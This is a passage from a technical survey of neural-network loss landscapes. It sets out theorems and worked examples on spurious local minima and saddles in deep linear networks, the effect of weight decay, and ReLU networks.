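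Sun and colleagues therefore group the spin-glass result with the theorems on linear networks, although they value its unusually full description of saddles as well as minima. Later researchers tried to generalise the result. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) linked a more general spin glass to residual networks, which have connections that skip layers. In *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (2020), Baskerville, Keating and colleagues removed the restriction to ReLU but described the original assumptions as very strong. According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), researchers have more recently mostly stopped deriving explicit links between spin glasses and neural networks, and use spin glasses as a convenient setting for studying gradient descent.

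The main evidence for an approximate guarantee is now the theorem for linear networks and the observation that large networks reach similar losses from different starting points. Neither shows that the local minima of a nonlinear network have low loss.

### Spurious minima are typical of nonlinear networks

Researchers on the opposite side have proofs about networks whose activations depend on the inputs and weights. Safran and Shamir asked whether the positive results for problems such as matrix completion carry over to networks. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2017), they proved that a ReLU network trained to match a teacher network can have spurious minima even when the two have the same form and the inputs are Gaussian. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie proved in *Small Nonlinearities in Activation Functions Create Bad Local Minima in Neural Networks* (2018)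 that a ReLU network with one output and one hidden layer of at least two neurons has infinitely many spurious minima on any dataset of distinct inputs that a linear model cannot fit exactly. Ding, Li and Sun proved in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* (2019) that, for almost any activation and any width and depth, some choice of labels creates spurious minima if there is enough data.

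These theorems make it harder to dismiss earlier counterexamples as artefacts of contrived data, of networks too small to fit their data, or of the flat part of the ReLU. Most real datasets meet the conditions of Yun and colleagues' theorem, which even covers an activation with slope 1 for negative inputs and 1 + ε for positive ones, however small ε is. The networks of Ding and colleagues can be arbitrarily wide and have smooth activations. Yun and colleagues conclude that in general only linear networks lack spurious minima, and that lessons from linear networks may not be robust.

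Their result is also a problem for the approximate guarantee. The minima that Yun and colleagues construct have the same loss as the best linear fit, so on strongly nonlinear data they can be far worse than the global minimum. But the proof that such minima exist does not show how often training ends at one. Safran and Shamir found that gradient descent often did so in their setting when the student was no wider than the teacher. Ding and colleagues write that wide networks need not be hard to train, but that the absence of spurious minima may not be what makes them easier to train.

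### A weaker or redesigned guarantee extends

One can accept all these counterexamples and still look for a useful theorem. Sun and colleagues describe one: a deep network has no spurious valleys if its last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are training examples and its activation meets certain conditions, including being strictly increasing. Spurious minima can still exist in flat regions, but Sun and colleagues suspect that few training runs end at them, which would fit the experience that wide networks are easier to train. They also say that the landscape theorems are not enough to prove this.

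The other option is to change the model so that every local minimum is global. Some proofs for matrix factorisation already do this by adding a penalty. For binary classification, Sun and colleagues review a theorem that adding one exponential neuron, with a penalty on its output weight, makes every local minimum global if the original network can classify all the training data correctly. Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) studied student networks trained to match certain ReLU teachers on Gaussian inputs. In *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*, they proved that adding a learned linear connection from input to output removes every spurious minimum with nonnegative output weights if the student is at least as wide as the teacher. They also constructed a three-neuron teacher for which such minima exist at every student width of three or more without that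 connection.

This approach is attractive because practitioners can choose what they train, so if a small change gives a network a guarantee, they can use the changed network. But the change may replace one difficulty with another. Sun and colleagues mention simple examples in which the exponential neuron removes a spurious minimum but creates a descending path from it to infinity, so gradient descent may diverge.

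### Minima are the wrong thing to study

Even a complete guarantee about minima might not explain why training succeeds, partly because training can also get stuck at saddles. In an influential 2014 paper, which Sun and colleagues discuss, Dauphin and colleagues argued that a run stuck at a high loss is more likely to be at a saddle than at a local minimum, because most local minima have a loss close to that of the global minimum. Unlike ordinary matrix factorisation problems, deep networks can also have non-strict saddles, which training from a random start is not guaranteed to avoid.

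The path that training takes may also matter more than the landscape as a whole. For extremely wide networks, several proofs show that gradient descent from a random start stays in a region where every critical point is a global minimum, so spurious minima elsewhere don't affect it. As Sun and colleagues note, these proofs require much wider networks than people use, and in experiments practical training behaves differently from the linearised training that the theory describes.

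A different argument starts from the target function. The parity of a set of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are ones and 0 otherwise. A network can represent any parity function, but gradient descent cannot learn in polynomially many steps which of the input bits belong to the set. Yet networks learn many practical tasks well. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, argue that any explanation of this success must depend on the target. They prove that in tree tensor networks, a nonlinear generalisation of deep linear networks that can represent parities, every local minimum that meets a minimum-norm condition is global for every target the network can represent. They suggest that highly degenerate saddles can make parities hard to learn.

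A guarantee about minima is still useful, because without one, something else has to explain why training avoids the bad minima.

### Where the answers part

These views are partly compatible. The minima of Yun and colleagues, for instance, can exist in a wide network without spurious valleys, because they are not strictly lower than all the points around them. The real disagreements concern five questions:

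- Does depth alone break the guarantee? Kawaguchi's theorem keeps every local minimum global in linear networks of any depth, but non-strict saddles appear once there are three or more weight matrices.
- Does nonlinearity break it? The counterexamples show that the exact guarantee fails in many settings. An approximate one could still hold if training rarely reaches the bad minima.
- Does width repair it? In the spin-glass model, larger networks have better minima. The counterexamples of Ding and colleagues persist at any width, though width may still remove the valleys around them.
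- Does a change of architecture or objective repair it, and does the changed model still resemble the networks that people train?
- Would a guarantee explain why training succeeds, given that saddles can slow it down and that some targets remain hard even without bad minima?

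## What depth changes when every layer is linear

A deep linear network with weight matrices W₁, …, Wₖ computes a single matrix, R = Wₖ⋯W₁. Adding layers doesn't let the network represent anything new, so any difference between its landscape and that of a two-layer linear network comes from depth alone. R can be any matrix of the right size whose rank is at most d, the width of the narrowest layer, counting the input and output as layers. A hidden layer narrower than both the input and output is called a bottleneck.

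Under the squared loss, depth does no harm beyond creating non-strict saddles, but weight decay can turn these into spurious minima.

### From two matrices to many

By the late 1980s, several researchers believed, based on simulations, that local minima were rarely a problem when training networks with gradient methods, but no theorem supported this. *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* (Baldi and Hornik, 1989) proved one for linear networks with two weight matrices.

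Baldi and Hornik studied a linear network with n inputs, n outputs and p hidden neurons. Without a rank limit, the best linear fit is the ordinary least-squares matrix, whose predictions have a covariance matrix with eigenvalues λ₁ > λ₂ > … > λₙ. At a critical point where both factors have full rank, the network projects the least-squares predictions onto p of the n eigenvectors. Its loss is the total squared size of the labels minus the p matching eigenvalues. Picking the p largest eigenvalues gives the global minimum, and every other choice gives a saddle. With ten outputs and three hidden neurons, for example, 119 of the 120 choices give saddles. Critical points with factors of lower rank are saddles too. In a related paper, Baldi noted that saddles with a lower loss are harder to escape because fewer directions lead down from them.

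Baldi and Hornik also wrote, without giving a proof, that the main features of this landscape carry over to several hidden layers. Kawaguchi supplied the proof in 2016, for any number of layers of any widths. The theorem assumes that the inputs vary in every direction, that there are no more outputs than inputs, that the covariance matrix between inputs and labels has full rank, and that the eigenvalues λᵢ are distinct. Every local minimum is then global, and every other critical point is a saddle. With two matrices all the saddles are strict, but with three or more some are not. (Kawaguchi counts the input as a layer, so the "three-layer" networks in the theorem have two weight matrices.)

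The non-strict saddles made the proof difficult. With two matrices, any point with zero gradient and nonnegative curvature is a global minimum. This is false with three, so a proof has to use more than the gradient and curvature at a single point. Later proofs compare a local minimum with nearby points.

### Lifting changes of the product to the factors

*Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima* (Lu and Kawaguchi, 2017) treats the product of the factors as one matrix R of rank at most d. It shows that small changes to R can be produced by small changes to the factors, so a local minimum in the factors is also a local minimum in R. *Depth creates no more spurious local minima* (Li Zhang, 2020) gives the shortest version of the argument.

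Suppose the network is at a local minimum and R has rank d. Splitting the network at its narrowest layer gives R = AB, where B is the product of the matrices before the split and A is the product of those after it. A and B both have rank d.

1. Any small change to A can come from the last matrix Wₖ alone, because the matrices between the cut and Wₖ lose no information. In the same way, any small change to B can come from W₁ alone.
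2. Every matrix of rank at most d that is close to R is a product of two matrices close to A and B.
3. If one of these neighbours of R had a lower loss, a small change to the weights would reach it, and the network would not be at a local minimum.

So R is a local minimum among all matrices of rank at most d. Finding the best such matrix under the squared loss is the two-factor problem, and all its local minima are global.

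This argument can fail if R has a lower rank. Take a network with one input, one hidden neuron and two outputs, and set A = (1, 0)ᵀ and B = 0, so that R = (0, 0)ᵀ. No small change to the factors reaches the neighbour (0, ε)ᵀ, because B would have to become nonzero while the first entry of A stayed close to 1, and that would change the first output as well.

Lu and Kawaguchi dealt with lower ranks by moving the factors to an equally good local minimum whose product has rank d. They assumed only that the inputs and the labels each vary in every direction, which does not guarantee that such a minimum exists. If the labels are uncorrelated with the inputs, R = 0 is the only best fit, so no product of rank d is equally good. Their conclusion still holds in this case, but it needs a different argument.

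### Unused directions

*Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (Laurent and von Brecht, 2017) gives an argument that works for low ranks, any dataset and many other losses. For two matrices, the argument takes only a few lines.

Let R = AB, and let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to R. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to A is GBᵀ, and the gradient with respect to B is AᵀG. Both are zero at a local minimum. Now suppose that the hidden layer has an unused direction, meaning a nonzero vector u with uᵀB = 0. Adding vuᵀ to A, for any vector v, leaves the product unchanged. If v is small enough, the new point is also a local minimum, because it has the same loss and lies close to the old one. Its gradient with respect to B is therefore zero too:

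(A + vuᵀ)ᵀG = 0.

Subtracting AᵀG = 0 leaves u(vᵀG) = 0 for every small v, so G = 0. If the loss is convex in R, then R has the lowest loss of all matrices, whatever their rank.

If there is no unused direction, the rank of B equals the width of the hidden layer. If this layer is also at least as wide as the input, B is square and invertible, so GBᵀ = 0 again gives G = 0. If the hidden layer is instead at least as wide as the output, the same proof works with A and B exchanged.

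For more matrices, Laurent and von Brecht repeat the step layer by layer. They conclude that a deep linear network has no spurious local minima for any convex, differentiable loss if every hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output. In classification, it is enough for each hidden layer to have at least as many neurons as there are classes. Yun and colleagues reach a similar result under the same width condition, but they assume only that the loss is differentiable in R and that its critical points are all global minima, so convexity is not essential.

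Differentiability is. The small network with A = (1, 0)ᵀ and B = 0 shows why. Up to a constant, Laurent and von Brecht's example is the loss |R₁| + max(1 − R₂, 0), which is convex and has its lowest value, 0, at R = (0, 1)ᵀ. At R = (0, 0)ᵀ the loss is 1. If A changes to (1 + a, b)ᵀ and B to t, with a, b and t small, the loss becomes

1 + |t|(1 + a) − tb,

which is at least 1 because b is much smaller than 1 + a. The point is therefore a spurious local minimum. It exists because |R₁| has a kink at zero, so even a tiny error in the first output costs more than the second output can gain. With R₁² in place of |R₁|, setting A = (1, b)ᵀ and B = b/2 lowers the loss to 1 − b²/4, and the minimum becomes a saddle.

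### Bottlenecks

A bottleneck limits the rank of R, so the unused-direction argument no longer covers every case. Zhang combined that argument with the lifting argument. At a local minimum, either G = 0 or both A and B have rank d. If both have rank d, small changes to A and B can be lifted to the individual layers. So, for any convex, differentiable loss, a deep linear network has spurious local minima exactly when the two-matrix network with hidden width d has them.

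Under the squared loss, the two-matrix network has no spurious local minima on any dataset, so a linear network of any depth has none either. Kawaguchi's result on local minima therefore holds without its assumptions about the data. Kamber and Parhi (2025), in *Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization*, treat it as settled that deep linear networks have no spurious minima under the squared loss, with or without a bottleneck.

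For other losses, a bottleneck can break the guarantee. Consider a network with two inputs, two outputs and one hidden neuron, so that R has rank at most 1, and the smooth, convex loss

(R₁₁ − 2)² + (R₂₂ − 1)² + 3(R₁₂² + R₂₁²).

The matrix diag(2, 0) has a loss of 1, and diag(0, 1) has a loss of 4. To improve on diag(0, 1), the network would have to raise R₁₁. But in a matrix of rank 1, R₁₂R₂₁ = R₁₁R₂₂, so raising R₁₁ also creates unwanted entries off the diagonal. As a result, the loss near diag(0, 1) is at least

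4 − 4R₁₁ + 6|R₁₁R₂₂|.

Here R₂₂ is close to 1, so the loss is never below 4, and the network has a spurious local minimum. If the off-diagonal errors had a weight of 1 instead of 3, this would be the ordinary squared loss, which counts errors in all directions equally once the inputs are rescaled. The 6 would then become a 2, and raising R₁₁ would lower the loss. The matrix sensing losses with spurious minima are also smooth and convex in the product but weight some errors much less than others.

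*Pure and Spurious Critical Points* (Trager, Kohn and Bruna, 2019) explains both cases by separating the set of matrices that the network can represent from the way the weights represent them. Writing R as a product creates extra critical points, but for convex losses none of these is a spurious local minimum. Any spurious local minimum must therefore come from the set of matrices itself. Without a bottleneck, this set contains every matrix, so it is convex and a convex loss on it has no spurious minima. With a bottleneck, it contains only matrices of rank at most d and isn't convex, since the average of two rank-1 matrices can have rank 2. The squared loss still has no spurious minima on this set because of a special geometric property that most other convex losses lack.

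### Linear residual networks

A residual layer adds its input to its output, so a layer whose weights are all zero passes its input on unchanged. A linear residual network computes

(I + Aₖ)⋯(I + A₁)x,

where the trainable matrices A₁, …, Aₖ are square. Hardt and Ma (2016), in *Identity Matters in Deep Learning*, studied its population loss when the labels come from a linear map M plus noise. They proved that every critical point is a global minimum as long as each Aᵢ has a spectral norm below 1, meaning that it shortens every vector. Inside this region there are no saddles at all.

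To prove this, let E be the difference between the product of the network's layers and M. The gradient with respect to Aᵢ is E multiplied on both sides by the transposes of the other layers, I + Aⱼ, and by the covariance matrix of the inputs. Since Aⱼ shortens every nonzero vector x, Aⱼx can never equal −x, so I + Aⱼ is invertible. If the inputs vary in every direction, their covariance matrix is invertible too, and the gradient is zero only when E is zero.

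The result is useful only if the region contains a solution. Hardt and Ma showed that it does if the determinant of M is positive and the network is deep enough. If k is also at least 3γ, where γ is the largest absolute logarithm of a singular value of M, there is a solution in which each Aᵢ has a norm of at most (4π + 3γ)/k. For γ = 1, 16 layers are enough to bring this bound below 1.

The theorem covers only part of the landscape. Setting Wᵢ = I + Aᵢ turns the residual network into an ordinary linear network, so its landscape is the ordinary one with the origin shifted. The ordinary network's saddle at Wᵢ = 0 is now at Aᵢ = −I, on the edge of the region the theorem covers. Training from small Aᵢ therefore starts in a region without saddles, but the theorem does not guarantee that it stays there. With one weight per layer and a target of −1, training must leave the region to reach the target,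 because every factor 1 + aᵢ inside the region is positive. Hardt and Ma avoid this problem by adding a coordinate to the inputs and labels, which makes the determinant of the target positive. Residual networks with activation functions need separate arguments.

### Three factors and a vanishing Hessian

The smallest example of a non-strict saddle caused by depth occurs in the loss (w₁w₂w₃ − 1)² of a three-layer network with one weight per layer. The derivative with respect to w₁ is 2(w₁w₂w₃ − 1)w₂w₃, and the other two derivatives have the same form. All three are zero at the global minima, where the product of the weights is 1, and on the three coordinate axes, where at least two weights are zero and the loss is 1.

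At a point (c, 0, 0), changing the other two weights gives a loss of about 1 − 2cw₂w₃. If c is not zero, the Hessian has the eigenvalue −2|c|, so the point is a strict saddle. As c approaches zero, this negative curvature disappears. Around the origin the loss is

1 − 2w₁w₂w₃ + (w₁w₂w₃)²,

which has no second-order terms, so the Hessian is the zero matrix. Yet the origin is not a local minimum. Along w₁ = w₂ = w₃ = t, the loss is about 1 − 2t³, which falls as t rises above zero. The origin is a non-strict saddle.

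With two weights, the loss at the origin had a curvature of −2 along w = v, because changing both weights together changes the product at second order. With three weights at zero, the product changes only if all three change. More generally, when k matrices are all zero, the loss first changes at order k. The factorisation argument needs a direction of negative curvature, so it fails for k ≥ 3, where the curvature at the origin is zero in every direction.

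Gradient flow from a random start need not converge to a non-strict saddle. In this example, it keeps the differences w₁² − w₂² and w₂² − w₃² constant. Both are zero at the origin, so a run can converge there only if all three weights start with the same magnitude, and the set of such starting points has zero volume. But this argument depends on conserved quantities specific to the example. The general theorem that random starts avoid strict saddles does not apply here.

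### Which saddles are non-strict

Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks*, classified every critical point of a deep linear network under the squared loss, using the same assumptions about the data as Kawaguchi. As in Baldi and Hornik's theorem, the product at a critical point captures some set of r eigenvectors, where r is the rank of the product. The point is a global minimum if r = d and the set contains the d largest eigenvalues. It is a non-strict saddle if three conditions hold:

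- The rank r is below the maximum d.
- The product captures the r largest eigenvalues, which makes it the best fit of rank r.
- No pair of layers has the spare capacity for a second-order escape.

All other critical points are strict saddles.

The third condition is the new one. A second-order change to the product alters two layers at once. To add a missing direction, the layers between these two must have rank greater than r, the rank of the full product, and so must the layers outside the pair, taken together with the covariance between inputs and labels. If either group has only rank r, changing that pair gives no way to escape the critical point. Achour and colleagues call a critical point "tightened" when every pair has at least one group of rank r. This happens, for example, when three of the weight matrices have rank r.

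In the example with three weights, r = 0 and d = 1. At (c, 0, 0), changing w₂ and w₃ together changes the product w₁w₂w₃ because w₁ = c is nonzero, which gives the loss a direction of negative curvature. At the origin, changing any two weights leaves the product at zero because the third weight is zero. Every saddle of a two-matrix network is strict because the only pair of matrices includes every layer, so no remaining layer can make the product zero.

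A slightly larger case shows where the two kinds of saddle occur. The factors are 2 by 2, the target is diag(2, 1), and the loss is ‖R − diag(2, 1)‖².

| Product R | Loss | With two factors | With three factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| zero | 5 | strict saddle | strict or non-strict saddle |
| diag(0, 1) | 4 | strict saddle | strict saddle |
| diag(2, 0) | 1 | strict saddle | strict or non-strict saddle |
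| diag(2, 1) | 0 | global minimum | global minimum |

At diag(0, 1), the network can escape at any depth as in the two-factor proof, by turning the direction it uses towards the one with the larger singular value. At diag(2, 0), it already uses the best direction and has to add a second. If the bottom right entry of every factor is zero, adding that direction means minimising (w₁w₂w₃ − 1)² starting from the origin. If one factor has a nonzero entry there, the saddle is strict. The same product can therefore occur at a strict or a non-strict saddle, depending on the factors.

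Non-strict saddles occur at d loss levels, one for each rank from 0 to d − 1. In an experiment with five-layer networks, Achour and colleagues found that training took much longer to leave the neighbourhood of a non-strict saddle than of a strict one. They also cite a proof that gradient flow on a deep linear network almost always converges to the best fit of some rank. This does not guarantee a global minimum, because the rank could be below d. For linear networks that are wide enough, however, they reinterpret an existing convergence proof to show that gradient descent from a standard random start does not encounter non-strict saddles.

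### Weight decay with three factors

The results on local minima so far rely either on changing the factors without changing the loss or on treating the product as a single variable. Weight decay rules out both approaches. It penalises each matrix separately, so two sets of factors with the same product can have different losses.

Adding weight decay to the three-weight example gives

(w₁w₂w₃ − 1)² + 0.1(w₁² + w₂² + w₃²).

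Near the origin, the penalty grows quadratically while the first term falls only cubically, so the penalty dominates. The Hessian at the origin is now 0.2 times the identity, which makes the former non-strict saddle a strict local minimum with a loss of 1.

To find the other critical points, set each derivative to zero and multiply it by its own weight. This gives

0.1wᵢ² = w₁w₂w₃(1 − w₁w₂w₃)

for all three weights, so they must have the same magnitude w. If w is not zero, the product is positive, and the condition becomes

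w − w⁴ = 0.1.

The equation has two positive solutions. At w ≈ 0.964 the loss is about 0.29, which is the global minimum. At w ≈ 0.100 the loss is about 1.001, and there is a strict saddle on the ridge between the two minima. Gradient descent with small steps reaches the global minimum if every weight starts at 0.2, but if every weight starts at 0.05, it shrinks them to zero and stops at the spurious minimum.

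With two weights, the same penalty does not make the origin a local minimum. The Hessian of (w₁w₂ − 1)² + 0.1(w₁² + w₂²) at the origin has 0.2 on the diagonal and −2 off it, so its eigenvalues are 2.2 and −1.8, and the origin is still a strict saddle. The global minima are at w₁ = w₂ = ±√0.9, where the loss is 0.19. Near the origin, the penalty and the decrease in the first term are both quadratic, so a weak penalty cannot create a local minimum there, whereas any positive penalty does so with three weights.

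The strength of the penalty determines which of the two minima is global. For a penalty of c on each squared weight, the threshold that Kamber and Parhi derived for regularised scalar factorisation is c ≈ 0.397 in this example. The origin is the spurious minimum below this threshold and the global minimum above it, where the nonzero minimum is spurious until it disappears at c ≈ 0.472.

When the penalty is weak, the ridge for k weights lies at about w = c^(1/(k−2)), which is much further from the origin in a deep network than in a shallow one. If c = 0.0001, it is at about 0.0001 for three weights and about 0.32 for ten. The spurious minimum at zero is therefore easy to avoid in a shallow product but can matter in a deep one that starts from small weights.

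### The general theorem with weight decay

Chen and colleagues worked out the landscape for matrices of any size. Their loss is

‖Wₖ⋯W₁ − Y‖² + λ₁‖W₁‖² + … + λₖ‖Wₖ‖²,

with every λᵢ positive. With two factors, as earlier work had shown, every critical point is a global minimum or a strict saddle. With three or more, there can be spurious local minima.

At every critical point, the factors have the same singular values once each Wᵢ is multiplied by √λᵢ. Each of these singular values σ is paired with a singular value y of the target and satisfies the scalar equation

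σ²ᵏ⁻¹ − √Λ y σᵏ⁻¹ + Λσ = 0,

where Λ is the product λ₁λ₂⋯λₖ. For k = 3, y = 1 and λᵢ = 0.1, substituting σ = √0.1 w and dividing by σ gives the equation w − w⁴ = 0.1 from the example. (Chen and colleagues leave out networks with a single weight per layer, which are simple enough to solve directly.)

For k ≥ 3, the equation always has the solution zero and may have one or two positive solutions. These determine the type of critical point:

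- If the factors fit the r largest singular values of the target, each with the larger of two positive solutions, and set the rest to zero, the point is a local minimum. It is global only if every σᵢ, including the zeros, also minimises (xᵏ − √Λ yᵢ)² + Λkx² over x ≥ 0.
- If the factors use the smaller of two positive solutions anywhere, or fit a singular value while skipping a larger one, the point is a strict saddle.
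- If the two positive solutions coincide for some fitted singular value and the factors skip no larger one, the point is a non-strict saddle.

For the target diag(2, 1), three factors and a weak penalty, the loss has local minima near the products diag(2, 1) and diag(2, 0), and another at zero. Without the penalty, diag(2, 0) and zero are the products with non-strict saddles. A network can still escape such a saddle by learning a missing direction, which lowers the loss at third order, but the penalty outweighs that decrease. There is no local minimum near diag(0, 1), where the network can escape at second order.

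Non-strict saddles remain only when two positive solutions coincide. Chen and colleagues' condition for excluding them simplifies to

Λ ≠ kᵏ(k − 2)ᵏ⁻² / (2k − 2)²ᵏ⁻² · yᵢ²ᵏ⁻²

for every singular value yᵢ that the factors can fit. For k = 3 and y = 1 the right-hand side is 27/256, which corresponds to a penalty of about 0.472 on each squared weight, the strength at which the nonzero minimum vanished in the example. Each singular value rules out only one value of Λ, so almost any choice of penalties meets the condition. Every critical point is then a local minimum or a strict saddle, and gradient descent from a random start almost always converges to a local minimum. But that minimum may be spurious. In a product of three or more matrices, weight decay thus gives up the half of the guarantee that held without it, that every local minimum is global, and almost always restores the half that failed,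 that every saddle is strict.

The theorem allows any layer widths and repeated singular values, but it applies to network training only when the inputs are orthogonal, meaning that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Without weight decay, one can reduce other inputs to this case by absorbing their covariance into the first weight matrix. With weight decay, this substitution changes the penalty on that matrix, so the exact classification does not apply to ordinary data. The local minimum at zero exists for any inputs. With three or more layers and the squared loss, the data term has no second-order part when all the weights are zero, so any positive weight decay makes that point a strict local minimum.

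## How a nonlinear activation creates spurious local minima on finite data

Putting an activation function φ between two weight matrices changes the output from W₂W₁x to W₂φ(W₁x), which no longer depends on the weights only through their product. The network also loses most of its symmetry. In a linear network, replacing W₁ by GW₁ and W₂ by W₂G⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for any invertible matrix G. With the activation, this works only if φ(Gz) = Gφ(z) for every z. For most activations, the only such matrices are those that reorder the neurons. ReLU also allows rescaling, because ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z) for any positive c.

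These changes undermine the unused-direction argument for linear networks. If a ReLU neuron is off on every training example, changing its output weights doesn't affect the loss, just as with an unused neuron in a linear network. But the slope of the ReLU is zero there, so the gradient with respect to the neuron's input weights is zero however large the error is, and the argument can't be used to infer anything about the error.

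### One neuron and one example

The smallest nonlinear case has one neuron and one training example. Its loss is (y − vφ(wx))², where x and y are nonzero and φ is continuous. Ding and colleagues proved that this loss has no spurious local minima exactly when no zero of φ is a local minimum or maximum of φ.

If φ(wx) is not zero, moving v towards y/φ(wx) lowers the loss unless the fit is already exact. If φ(wx) is zero, the output is zero, and changing v alone has no effect. If φ takes both signs near this zero, a small change in w (and in v, if v is zero) gives the output the same sign as y and lowers the loss. But if the zero is a local minimum of φ, then φ is nonnegative nearby. When v has the opposite sign to y, every small change therefore leaves the output at zero or moves it further from y, so the point is a spurious local minimum. The same happens at a local maximum of φ when v has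 the same sign as y.

With x = y = 1, the condition gives different answers for three activations that Sun and colleagues use as examples:

- ReLU is zero at every t ≤ 0, and each of these zeros is a local minimum of the function, so every point with negative w is a spurious minimum, as in the earlier one-weight example.
- The square, t², has a zero at its minimum. The loss has spurious minima at w = 0 for every negative v. At v = −1, for example, it is (1 + w²)², which rises as w moves away from zero.
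- The function t² + 1 has no zeros. The derivative of the loss with respect to v vanishes only when v(w² + 1) = 1, so every critical point is a global minimum.

A network with the square activation resembles a three-layer linear network, since vw² is a product of three weights, two of which are equal. In a linear network with weights −1, 0 and 0, moving the two zero weights in opposite directions lowers the loss. The square activation keeps these two weights equal, so they cannot move in opposite directions.

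A strictly increasing activation has no local minima or maxima, so it always meets the condition. Ding and colleagues at first conjectured that wide networks with such activations have no spurious minima on generic data. They proved this for two training examples, under stronger conditions on the activation. Their proof failed for three training examples and three neurons, which led them to their counterexamples.

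### Three examples and the best affine fit

Three examples are also enough to show how a ReLU network can get stuck when all its neurons are working. Take the examples (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), and a network with two neurons:

f(x) = v₁ ReLU(w₁x + b₁) + v₂ ReLU(w₂x + b₂).

The network can fit the data exactly by computing ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). If both input weights w are 0, both offsets b are 1 and both output weights v are 1/3, each neuron has an input of 1 on every example. Both neurons are then active, and the output is 2/3 everywhere.

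As long as every input weight and offset changes by less than ½, both neurons stay on for all three examples. The output on the data is then px + q, where p = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ and q = v₁b₁ + v₂b₂, and the total squared error is

2p² + 3(q − 2/3)² + 2/3.

This is never below 2/3, so the point is a local minimum. It is spurious because the exact fit has an error of 0.

All the data lie on the straight part of the ReLU, so small changes to the weights produce only affine functions (linear functions plus a constant). The best affine fit is the constant 2/3. To improve on it, the network has to switch a neuron off for some examples but not others, and no small change does this.

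The argument works at any width. With m neurons, setting each output weight to 2/(3m) gives the same output and local minimum. Yun and colleagues make this point about networks with more neurons than training examples. At every width, the region where all neurons are on for all examples has positive volume. If a linear model cannot fit the data, any local minimum in this region is spurious, even if the network has enough neurons to fit any labels with other weights.

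### Inactive neurons

A ReLU neuron that is off on every example is a second source of spurious minima. Small changes to the weights leave it off, so the loss nearby equals that of the smaller network without it. Every local minimum of the smaller network is therefore a local minimum of the larger one, and that minimum is spurious if the larger network can fit the data better.

In the three-point example, the two-neuron network has local minima at several heights, depending on which neurons are on for which examples:

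| First neuron | Second neuron | Outputs at −1, 0 and 1 | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| off on all | off on all | 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| on at 1 only | off on all | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| on for all | on for all | 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 2/3 |
| on at 1 only | on at −1 only | 1, 0, 1 | 0 |

Each row corresponds to a different cell, a region of parameter space where the pattern of on and off neurons stays fixed. *Piecewise linear activations substantially shape the loss surfaces of neural networks* (He, Wang and Tao, 2020) proves that, for regression with a convex loss and a network with one hidden layer and activations made of two straight pieces, every local minimum inside a cell has the lowest loss in that cell.

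The factorisation argument still applies inside a cell, a region of parameter space where the same neurons stay on for each example. The output on each example is then the sum of vⱼ(wⱼx + bⱼ) over the neurons that are on, so the loss is convex in the products vⱼwⱼ and vⱼbⱼ. If an output weight vⱼ is zero, the neuron's input weights can change without affecting the loss, and the unused-direction argument applies again. A linear network has only one cell, but a nonlinear network has several, and the argument does not extend across them. Spurious minima arise because the best points of different cells have different losses.

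Even inside a cell, as He and colleagues point out, the network is not a product of weight matrices, because different examples can switch on different neurons. Their proof covers networks with one hidden layer, and they leave open whether deeper networks have the same structure.

### The general theorems

Yun and colleagues' theorem extends the three-point construction to almost any dataset. They take the best linear fit and add a constant large enough to make it positive on every example. One neuron computes this shifted fit, and the output layer subtracts the constant. The other neurons are also active, but their output weights are zero. This construction gives infinitely many spurious local minima, because the first neuron's input weights and offset can be multiplied by any positive number if its output weight is divided by the same number.

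The harder part of the proof is showing that a better point exists. Yun and colleagues sort the examples by the linear fit's prediction and look for a split where the errors on each side do not sum to zero. Two neurons with kinks in the gap can then shift the predictions of the two groups by different amounts, which lowers the loss. If no such split exists, as in the three-point example, they need a more delicate argument.

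In a deep network, the data must stay on a straight part of the activation in every layer. For ReLU, large enough offsets ensure this. If the straight part is a short interval, the first layer can shrink the signal to fit inside it, and the output layer can scale the signal back up. He et al. used such shifts and rescalings to extend the result to any depth, any piecewise-linear activation with a suitable kink, and several outputs. Ding et al. gave a similar construction for deep networks whose activation is straight only on some interval, but they assumed that the network could fit the data exactly to prove that the minima were spurious.

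Christof and Kowalczyk (2022), in *On the Omnipresence of Spurious Local Minima in Certain Neural Network Training*, removed that assumption with a proof that does not construct the better point by hand. It uses the universal approximation theorem. For a continuous activation that is not a polynomial, weighted sums of neurons can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. For the squared loss, the argument runs as follows:

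1. Suppose that the network cannot improve on the best affine fit. With at least two neurons in every hidden layer, it can compute this fit in one part and add a small multiple of another network's output in the rest.
2. By assumption, no such addition lowers the loss, whether its sign is positive or negative. The remaining error must therefore be uncorrelated with everything the added network can compute, including the output of any single neuron.
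3. Sums of neurons can approximate any continuous function, including the error itself. The error is then uncorrelated with itself, so it is zero, and the target must have been affine.

In the three-point example, the constant fit's errors (label minus output) are 1/3, −2/3 and 1/3. The neuron ReLU(x) outputs 0, 0 and 1, which correlate with these errors. Adding a third of the neuron's output to the constant fit lowers the total squared error from 2/3 to 5/9.

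The theorems all assume that no affine function fits the data, but they differ in their other conditions:

| Theorem | Network | Activation | Data and loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | one hidden layer of at least two neurons, one output | two straight pieces that meet at zero, such as ReLU | finite data with distinct inputs, squared loss |
| He and colleagues | any depth, every hidden layer wider than the output | piecewise linear, with a kink where the two slopes do not sum to zero | finite data with distinct inputs, most differentiable losses |
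| Christof and Kowalczyk | any depth, at least two neurons per hidden layer, one output | continuous, with a sloping straight segment, but not a polynomial | finite or infinite data, most differentiable losses for which a best affine fit exists |

Christof and Kowalczyk's theorem covers every continuous activation whose graph has a sloping straight segment, except those whose graph is straight everywhere. These make the network linear, and the guarantee holds for linear networks.

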